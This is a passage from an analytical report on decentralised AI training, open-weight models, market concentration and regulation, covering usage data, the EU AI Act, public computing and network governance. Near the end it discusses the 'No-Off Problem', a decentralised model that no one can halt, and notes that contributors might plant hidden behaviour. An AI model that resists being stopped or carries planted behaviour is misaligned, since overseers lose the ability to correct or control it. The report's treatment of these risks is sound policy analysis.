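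The researchers suggest keeping each participant in the same stage, which would make the attack much harder, but the network would need to recognise when several nodes belonged to one participant. Neither measure would restrain a company with machines in every stage, as Pluralis had in its public run, because it could copy all the stages at the same moment, when they match.

If a model's weights could not be extracted, people could use the model only through the network and on the network's terms. This would disperse ownership only if the income and the votes on the rules were widely shared. A network could divide both among thousands of contributors, but keeping the weights unextractable would work equally well if a founder kept most of the shares.

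Even dispersed owners would share an interest in charging a high price. A listed company can have a million shareholders and still be a monopoly. The network would help lower prices if it competed with other suppliers, but anyone it refused to serve would have no copy of the model to use instead.

Enclosure would also make it harder to leave. If Covenant-72B had existed only inside Bittensor, Covenant AI would have had to abandon the model when it left. Contributors to an open model can threaten to take it elsewhere, which gives the people in charge a reason to treat them well. If the weights couldn't be extracted, contributors could withdraw only their computers, and Pluralis's run shows that threatening to do so gives them little leverage when others are waiting to join.

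Long argues that decentralised training would make frontier AI safer than it is under a few companies, because development would be more transparent and more people would help govern it. However, Long and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable unextractable weights, even if the training code and data were public, and that people could use the method to run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. That group would control who may use the model and for what.

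## Open weights and open standards: the market record

A developer cannot cut off access to a model for someone who already has a copy of its weights. Companies have published the weights of enough capable models to show how customers and rivals respond, and this record is the closest available to direct evidence on whether wider access limits market power. It is not evidence for decentralised training, because well-funded firms trained the leading open models centrally. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that companies had made every heavily used model in their data, open or closed.

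### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model on its Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

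That test is generous, and the lag grows to six months if an open model must have the higher score outright. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 (April 2026). That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so on the stricter test it was at least five months behind at release. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

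On other measures, open models lag closed ones by three to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs.

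The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so those models are not scored. However, Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, after the period Epoch AI covered. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

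These lags are surprisingly short given how little computing the open models used. Epoch AI's table lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147.4 and used about 86 times as much computing. Both computing figures are estimates, and the one for Grok 4 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 used only about twelve times as much computing as Covenant-72B, so a decentralised run could match an earlier frontier model long before it could match the computing used to train current ones, provided its data, experiments and engineers were as good as Moonshot's. The gap is still large, as Llama 2 70B, which Covenant-72B roughly equalled, scores 113.

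### Price and use in 2025

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one account. From May to September 2025, open models accounted for about 21 per cent of the tokens and about 4 per cent of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Their average score on a test of graduate-level science was about 90 per cent of the closed models' average.

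The revenue share follows almost entirely from the other figures. If open models handle 21 per cent of the tokens at 16 per cent of the closed price, their share of revenue is:

(0.21 × 0.16) ÷ (0.21 × 0.16 + 0.79) ≈ 4 per cent

A small share of revenue is therefore a poor sign of weak competition. Sellers who compete hard earn little.

Open models were cheap largely because many companies could sell the same one. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Nagle and Yue think that cheap open models probably hold down the price of closed ones too, but their data don't establish this. Prices within each family of models hardly moved during the study.

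It is unclear why so many customers paid more for closed models. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimate that customers used open models 63 to 88 per cent less than comparable closed ones, although the estimates were not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Alibaba's open Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at science and programming for less than a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 orders of magnitude more.

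Nagle and Yue then simulated a market in which all users of closed models switched to an open model whenever one was both better and cheaper. Average prices fell by about 70 per cent. Across the whole 2025 market, that would have saved customers roughly $25 billion. By the same method, the open models already in use were saving customers only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion.

The $25 billion estimate depends on strong assumptions. OpenRouter carries about 1 per cent of the market or less, and its users have chosen a service made for comparing models. Its traffic excludes chat subscriptions, direct contracts with the laboratories and models that companies run themselves, although the 100-trillion-token study *State of AI* (2026) calls it a representative cross-section. The simulation also treats customers as mistaken if they care about anything besides price and test scores. Some of the saving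 was available without open models, because closed laboratories also sell newer, cheaper versions. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

### Why a nearly equal model can lose

Small differences in quality matter more when a model works through a long task alone. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reports that the gap between open models and the top closed ones has narrowed to 3 per cent. But Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, highlights a harder test of command-line tasks from the same research. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model 67.9 per cent, so the open model failed almost twice as often.

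Suppose the closed model costs $1.00 per task and the open one $0.16 (the prices are invented), and an employee has to redo every failed task. If each failure costs the company $2, the average cost per task is $1.33 with the closed model and $0.80 with the open one. If each failure costs $10, the averages are $2.66 and $3.37. The closed model is cheaper overall when each failure costs more than about $5.40.

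Customers also buy more than a model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the other parts of a finished product: software that gives the model instructions and handles its errors, access to search and other tools, enough chips to answer quickly, and a contract. A bank may need a supplier that it can hold liable, which a downloaded file doesn't provide. Nagle and Yue add caution and misunderstanding as reasons for avoiding open models. They met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, and others that feared foreign interception even when they ran a foreign model on their own machines.

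Switching models also takes work, because companies adapt their instructions and internal tests to how their current model behaves. A large enough saving can outweigh that work. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### The shift in 2026

Since January 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have lost most of their share of OpenRouter's traffic. These are Taboga's estimates:

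| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64 per cent |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62 per cent |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23 per cent |

The other 77 per cent includes some closed models from other companies. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, counts only open-weight models and puts them at 69 per cent of the traffic from identified models around the start of June.

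Part of the increase came from free promotions in programming tools, which Dataconomy reports raised the token count of one Chinese open model, MiniMax M2.5. Token share is also a poor measure of revenue share. If all other models still cost 16 per cent as much per token as the four laboratories' closed models, those laboratories would collect about 65 per cent of the revenue from 23 per cent of the tokens. The laboratories' own traffic nearly tripled in the six months when their share fell sharply, because open models won most of the new use without displacing existing use.

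Even so, a lead in usage is not secure. Where customers can easily switch models, the four laboratories' share fell by 39 percentage points within six months, though the totals don't show how many existing customers left. Nobody has published comparable figures for companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which find it harder to switch.

A good open model may most threaten companies that sell similar models. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap. Running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost 29 per cent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but over three times as much as on GLM-5.2, and it generated text at about half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the days around its release, shares in Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM, fell by 35 per cent, MiniMax's by 17 per cent and Nvidia's by 5 per cent. Futures contracts tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 per cent. Taboga warns that other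 news also moved prices in those days, including renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, and that the futures trade on thin cryptocurrency markets. But the pattern fits his argument that a company with only a model can't absorb a new rival because it lacks the customers, apps and data centres that let other companies do so.

A decentralised network would start in Zhipu's position or a worse one. Moonshot had a model close to the frontier but still had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

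### Who pays for open models

Companies decide release by release whether to publish their weights. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. In their model, companies publish weights for longer-term advantages, so a company may stop if its strategy changes. Some companies in Epoch AI's table have already withheld important models. Meta, which built its reputation among developers with the open Llama models, offered Muse Spark only as a hosted service in April 2026. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed.

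Open models may also depend on the closed laboratories they compete with. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3, and no court has ruled on the accusations. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations are true, open models are largely free-riding on research that closed laboratories paid for. He also suspects that Chinese industrial policy helps fund the open models, though he calls this speculation.

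Distillation may become less useful as tasks get longer. If a copied model has a probability ε of straying from its teacher's path at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

A copy that makes an error on one step in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one over a thousand steps. It has seen few examples of how to recover, because its teacher rarely made the same mistakes. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that the most valuable material is now the practice environments in which laboratories train their models, which are much easier to hide than answers. If copying explains much of the short lag, the lag could grow. If it doesn't, the Chinese laboratories have found much cheaper ways to train, and decentralised projects could learn from what they publish.

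Long's case for pooled training is strongest here, because a network that many contributors paid for might keep releasing models after companies had lost interest. But Long would keep the weights private so that contributors could recoup their money, which would remove most of the benefits described in this section.

### The critique of openness

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known argument against treating open models as a remedy for concentration, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that openness can let outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt a model, but argue that anyone who wants to build a large model, or serve one to many people, still needs computing power, data and skilled labour that a few companies control. Those companies also shape the tools, since most developers use PyTorch,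 which came from Meta, or other software from the same group. Outsiders who build on a company's open model find its faults and extend its uses for free, and the company can use their work in its own products. On this view, openness alone does little to reduce these companies' power and may even strengthen it.

The record since then supports them on computing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while the use of open models grew quickly. Even free models need chips to run, and people run models more when they are cheap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so the right to download it is of little use to a school or a small business.

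Use of open models is also concentrated. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for hosted open models in late 2025 and found that the five most popular families accounted for 87 per cent of demand.

An open model family with a third of the demand gives its developer much less power over prices than a closed model with the same share, because other companies can sell the same weights. The sixteen hosts of DeepSeek-V3 competed, and their customers paid less. Some open models are also small enough for ordinary hardware. OpenAI designed its GPT-OSS models to run on hardware as modest as a consumer graphics card. Interconnects expects a few frontier laboratories to form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models bring in more money in total, spread across many companies.

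None of these replies meets LeCun's objection that people who download a model had no say in making it.

Distribution is also concentrated. Most developers get open models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million of them. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. Eighteen million developers and more than 200,000 companies use the site, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting models from every developer and would not require Nvidia chips.

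Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage, for instance by making models from the site run best on its own hardware. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiry may lead to no action, and Nvidia doesn't expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027.

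Open licences limit what a bad owner could do. If Nvidia started to favour some models, developers could put copies elsewhere, much as Covenant-72B remained usable when its makers left Bittensor. But they would lose the convenience of finding everything in one place, and it would be hard to get 18 million people to move.

### When a government cuts off access

In the clearest recent test of power over access, US officials ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping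 US Order* (2026).

Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The order did not require this, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic said it was the only way to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

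The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the examples it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The government's account is largely missing. The interruption seems to have been short, since Taboga includes Fable 5 in a list of rival models' prices at the time of Kimi K3's release in July.

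Competition between companies offers limited protection against this kind of power. The lead in capability changes hands often, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are all American, so one government could send them all the same letter. Someone who had downloaded Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, both published that April, could have kept using the model regardless of what any government told its developer.

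For most customers the practical difference was smaller. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed available, so customers could switch to another closed model within hours. Open weights would have mattered more if the order had covered every American model or lasted for years. But a downloaded model would then have become outdated, and foreign users who rented American computers to run it might have lost access to those computers too.

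Open weights cannot be recalled once released, which is a drawback if the model proves dangerous. Anthropic could have fixed or withdrawn Fable 5, a closed model, if its flaw had been as dangerous as officials apparently feared.

Companies can cut off access as well. OpenAI plans to withdraw its models from Cursor, a popular programming tool, in November 2026, because Elon Musk's SpaceX has bought the company that makes it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI said it could not be sure SpaceX would respect its contract. Cursor has some protection because it can switch to open models without permission, but they would not be an equal replacement.

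### A common plug for tools

Open standards are meant to reduce a different source of power, the difficulty of switching suppliers. The best-known example in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024.

A language model only produces text, so it needs an application to search a company's database and return the result. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool. Ten applications and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. If they all follow one standard, developers only have to implement it once for each application and each tool, or 60 times in total.

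With MCP, a tool's owner runs a small program called a server, which lists the jobs the tool can do and the information each one requires. The application shows this list to the model. When the model's output includes a request for one of the jobs, the application passes the request to the server and returns the result to the model. This works the same way whichever company made the model, so a customer can in principle replace Claude with GPT-5.5 or Kimi and keep the same servers.

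In December 2025, Anthropic transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also support it. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide on technical changes. This arrangement makes it hard for one company to change the standard to its own advantage. It offers less protection against decisions that suit all the large companies, since they set up the foundation and fund it.

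There is little direct evidence that MCP has made customers more likely to switch. Taboga counts a company's MCP setup among its switching costs, because someone has to configure each server and give it passwords and permissions. The standard saves customers from rewriting connectors, but it doesn't transfer a user's chat history or instructions that staff have spent months adjusting to one model.

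OpenRouter offers an indirect comparison because it gives developers a common way to call every model. Open models' share of its traffic did not rise much above a fifth for most of 2025, but in 2026 it rose within months. A common interface seems to help customers take up other models quickly once they have a reason to, but does not seem to provide that reason. The replacement may still behave differently. Li and colleagues found that companies hosting the same open model differed in speed, reliability, price and how much text they accepted at once.

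A company can also follow the standard while keeping control of the product around it. For example, the maker of a popular chatbot can accept any MCP server in principle but still decide which ones appear in the menu most users see.

### The Android precedent

Google built its position in mobile phones on open code. It publishes the core of Android, which any manufacturer may use and change. The Play Store, Google Maps and the software that many other apps rely on are closed, and manufacturers need a licence from Google to install them.

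In 2018, the European Commission found that Google had used those licences to protect its search engine. Manufacturers had the right to change Android's code, but those that wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search app and browser too, and promise not to sell phones running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

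For about a year after May 2019, Huawei phones with much the same open Android code sold well only where customers had an alternative to Google's app store. That month, US trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could still use the open part of Android, and did. Its sales fell outside China and rose at home, where phones already came without Google's apps and customers used Chinese app stores. Patriotic buying probably explains some of the difference, and from 2020 further restrictions on chips hurt Huawei everywhere.

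## Law and policy: the governance these approaches would need

Governments that want to control frontier AI benefit from its concentration. Training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that officials can find the buildings, identify the owners and tell them to stop. If training spread to many owners, officials would lose part of that power, and policymakers would have to weigh this loss against any reduction in monopoly risk.

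### What dispersal does to oversight

A regulator who looks for giant data centres could miss a training run spread over many ordinary ones. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute would be harder to enforce, because no single cloud company would see the whole run. Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, monitor large workloads and share information with one another, but think this work is moving too slowly.

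Stopping a model would become harder too. Governments keep some control over open-weight models, because serving a large model to many people usually takes a data centre whose owner officials can identify. If a network ran the model on its members' machines with nobody in charge, officials would have no obvious person to contact.

Decentralised projects could also spread dangerous abilities. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but propose judging it by marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. By that test today's networks add very little risk, since anyone who wants a capable model without a company's controls can download Kimi K3, which is far better than Covenant-72B. If companies stopped releasing open weights, the marginal risk would rise, but the case for pooled training would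 also be stronger.

*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, published by Transformer when the main example was a 10-billion-parameter model, gives a less worrying picture. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. This is a good answer to fears about multi-site training by large companies, but it applies less well to machines pooled by strangers, though no such pool has come near frontier scale. Transformer expects reinforcement learning to make tracking harder, because it depends less on large facilities and fast links.

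Export controls on chips should remain effective because a frontier training run still needs as many chips, even if low-communication methods let people combine them in new ways. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory. However, such controls make training harder to disperse, since a country that can't buy modern chips can't contribute them to a network.

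### Shared control and the "No-Off Problem"

Long argues that decentralised training would make frontier AI safer, partly by giving companies less reason to race. He writes that companies take risks because they fear falling behind, but that if a network had more computing power than any company, rivals would gain more by joining it than by racing. He also argues that users could look for planted behaviour because the training recipe and data would be public. Participants would have to approve changes to the model, and nobody could take the weights and remove the safeguards in private.

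The argument about racing depends on the network outgrowing the leading companies, which the projections make unlikely. A network that trails them would not change the race. Long's further claim that publishing the recipe entirely removes the danger of hidden behaviour is too strong. Developers who know everything about their own training data still find surprises in their models, and a network's contributors might also plant hidden behaviour. Approval by participants is a safeguard only if votes are widely spread, and Long accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence.

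He calls the difficulty of halting such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the core risk of his own proposal. The model keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold it. If a model needs 50 machines and the network has 1,000 that can take over one another's parts, at least 951 would have to leave before newcomers replaced them. If the model earned money, the departing hosts would have to give up that income, and outsiders would have to decline to replace them.

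As better security lets a network reject bad work more reliably, outsiders have fewer ways to disrupt a dangerous training run, until only physical measures such as cutting communications are left. Long offers no solution to this problem, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear one among the people building these systems.

No existing training network has this problem in full, because each still depends on a company or a few validators, but the problem would arise if decentralisation succeeded.

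### Two training runs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier ones on the provider of a model with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

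| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compared with 10²³ | 0.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Compared with 10²⁵ | 0.006 times | 0.048 times |
| Likely status | not a general-purpose model | general-purpose, without presumed systemic risk |
| When the duties apply | from August 2027, if at all | from publication in March 2026 |

INTELLECT-1's status is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data. INTELLECT-1 has ten billion parameters but only one trillion tokens of training text. The Commission considers 10²³ FLOP typical for a model with one billion parameters, which by the usual rule means almost 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow exceptions in both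 directions, and they don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. But INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is not far above guessing, which makes it hard to argue that the model does a wide range of tasks competently.

Covenant-72B is well inside its category. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), providers must estimate training compute to within 30 per cent. Covenant AI had to calculate how much text its participants processed, and its network left out almost a third of their submissions. Counting that rejected work would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would not change the model's category. A network with a total close to 10²⁵ FLOP would need better records. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, but Covenant-72B is far less capable than those.

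#### Who is the provider?

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When a consortium develops one, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the case, according to LexBlog. Covenant AI chose the design and the data and published the model, so it is probably the provider. The people who lent it servers are not, and neither is a website that only hosts the file.

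A network without a coordinator would be a much harder case, because the "consortium itself" might be a collection of blockchain wallets with no legal existence, no address and nobody to sign a document. Its members would be safest setting up a foundation or cooperative to take on the duties. That would give the network a central body again, although the members could still control it through votes.

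#### What the open-source exemption covers

Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the first two. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. Models with systemic risk are not exempt.

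Covenant-72B probably qualifies for the exemption because its weights are public under an Apache licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider may not charge for access. Covenant AI's participants received cryptocurrency for their work, but that is different from charging users, so it shouldn't remove the exemption. No court has considered such a case. The paid, unextractable model that Long proposes would clearly not qualify.

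The two remaining duties are difficult for federated learning to meet. A coordinator has to summarise training data that it never sees by design, so it needs every hospital or publisher to describe its own data accurately. Federations that only adapt an existing model face lighter requirements. They usually become providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then they mostly have to document only their changes.

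The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) criticises the amendments for leaving the rules for general-purpose models untouched. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August. Later that month, it demanded information from more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Open-source providers must also publish these summaries.

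Decentralised runs could reach the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 if their compute grows fivefold a year. Such a run would use 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The model's provider would then have to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but nobody could carry out that order on a network that cannot be shut down. So a network would most need an accountable body at about the size where it started to matter commercially.

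### Public computing

Governments can address the shortage of chips by buying them and giving researchers time on them. Switzerland has gone furthest towards a complete public model. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the dataset.

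6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about thirteen times Covenant-72B's total, but below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Apertus was well behind the best models of its time, but it shows that a small country can train a large open model if its institutions already own a supercomputer. They trained Apertus on one machine in Lugano, so it is an argument for public ownership and only indirectly for decentralised training.

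The US programme spreads its resources more thinly. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners. Researchers apply for time on government machines or for services that the partners donate. The partners include Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so this alternative to the large companies depends partly on their donations.

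EuroHPC, which the EU runs with participating countries, is closer to the necessary scale. Its JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. If each did the work of one H100, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the whole machine for over a year, and JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists and physicists. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. One gigafactory, with chips two and a half times as fast as an H100, could complete a run two and a half times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. At their recent growth rate, the largest training runs would pass that size in about seven months.

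Konwinski proposes a "research commons" shared by universities, companies and public bodies, which would offer more than machine time. It would need frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, good engineers, and money from governments and philanthropists. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that its researchers, working with less, would find methods the laboratories overlook. Moonshot's record gives this hope some support, since it seems to have matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computing. But Moonshot is a company with one management and a product to sell, and a commons of many institutions might make decisions more slowly.

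Public computing mainly helps meet the second of the four conditions for reducing monopoly risk, that the model be competitive. It also lets people run large experiments that they otherwise couldn't. It supports control by many only if someone other than the funding government decides who gets the machines. A ministry that owned the leading public model would hold some of the concentrated political power that dispersing control is meant to prevent.

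The conflict with safety controls is fairly mild for a public supercomputer, because its operator can check projects and stop them. It is harder to resolve for Konwinski's commons. He argues that more researchers should work with frontier systems because safety depends on people finding one another's mistakes. But some abilities may be too dangerous to give to everyone who wants to study them, so the commons would also have to vet its members and decide who does the vetting.

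### Competition remedies and the right to switch

A court can order a dominant company to stop shutting out rivals. In September 2025 a US judge who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search barred it from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed, and the effects on AI are not yet measurable.

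Older remedies, such as number portability, have a longer record. From November 2003 US mobile operators had to let customers keep their numbers when they changed company. Minjung Park found in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) that average prices fell by 0.97 per cent for the plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84 per cent for medium plans and 6.81 per cent for the largest, whose users had most to gain from switching.

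The effect of such a rule depends on details such as how quickly transfers happen. In *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006), Seán Lyons compared countries and found lower prices and more switching where transferring a number took no more than five days, but no clear effect where it took longer.

An equivalent rule for AI could give people the right to move their chat history, saved preferences and instructions to another service. The technical side would resemble the Model Context Protocol, but companies would have to take part. Unlike a phone number, which works the same on every network, instructions that a company has tuned to one model may work badly on another, so the rule would probably help ordinary chatbot users more than businesses.

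Open banking is a closer match because it moves data. In 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to build a common interface that would let customers share their account data with other firms. More than ten million people and businesses were using it by mid-2024. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) found that investment in financial start-ups rose after many countries adopted similar policies. It also found, using British data, that small businesses formed new relationships with lenders. However, the study's model suggests that lenders may charge more to people who are costly to serve or who prefer to keep their data private.

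These remedies can change market outcomes, the fourth condition, only if a good alternative already exists. Mobile customers in 2003 could choose among several national networks. At present, making it easier to leave ChatGPT would mostly help Google and Anthropic. A decentralised network would benefit once it had a model people wanted.

Data-sharing mandates also give data to firms that may handle it carelessly. Open banking limits this risk by admitting only authorised firms, and the Google ruling restricts the search data to competitors who qualify. An AI rule would need a similar approval process, run by a regulator. If the incumbent could decide which rivals were safe enough, it could use safety as a reason to keep them out.

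### Access to clouds and chips

Rules already apply to cloud contracts. The EU's Data Act, in force for most purposes since September 2025, gives customers the right to move to another cloud provider and bans charges for switching from January 2027. Google responded early, dropping its data-transfer fees for departing customers in January 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft followed in March. For a developer tied to an investor's cloud, however, those fees are a minor obstacle compared with a contract that commits it to spend there and the scarcity of chips elsewhere.

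A stronger rule would require chip makers and cloud companies to serve all customers on fair terms, as railways and telephone companies have had to do. China imposed a version of this rule on Nvidia in 2020, when its competition authority approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair and reasonable terms. From 2022 the United States banned the export of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Nvidia could not satisfy both governments. In September 2025 the Chinese authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law.

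That case is the clearest conflict between fair access and safety controls. Export controls and the identity checks that Kryś and colleagues recommend both require sellers to discriminate between customers. The two aims are compatible only if the law lists the grounds on which a supplier may refuse a customer and lets that customer appeal. Fair access would then serve the second condition by letting newcomers buy hardware at the going price. It would not lower that price, and a pooled network would still bid against Anthropic and OpenAI.

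### Rules for a training network

The third condition, that many parties actually control the network, requires rules that the founders can't override. The hardest choice is how to count votes, because weighting votes by stake favours the rich, while giving each account one vote favours anyone who opens many accounts.

The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, pay in proportion to national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the budget, but each has one vote on the governing council. A government can't get more votes by paying more or by splitting itself into extra members. Fifty universities or national computing centres could copy this arrangement for a shared training run. A network of anonymous strangers would need admission checks to do the same, and would then lose the openness that permissionless networks are meant to have.

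#### Checking the work

Members also need to know that others did the work they claim. Ideally, each member would supply a short mathematical proof of its work with every update, but Long reports that no method is yet efficient enough for frontier models. One reason is that different computers round numbers differently and so get slightly different answers to the same calculation.

His alternative is a deposit. The network repeats a random sample of the work and confiscates the deposit of anyone it catches cheating. If it checks a share q of all jobs and pays g for each, cheating loses money on average when:

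deposit > g × (1 − q) ÷ q

With a payment of $10 and checks on 5 per cent of jobs, the deposit must exceed $190. Checking 20 per cent would lower this to $40, but the network would have to repeat four times as much work. Deposits also exclude people who have a good computer but little cash. The checks establish only that someone did the arithmetic correctly. A regulator would want a different audit that covers the data, the total compute and the finished model's abilities.

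#### A shared power to stop

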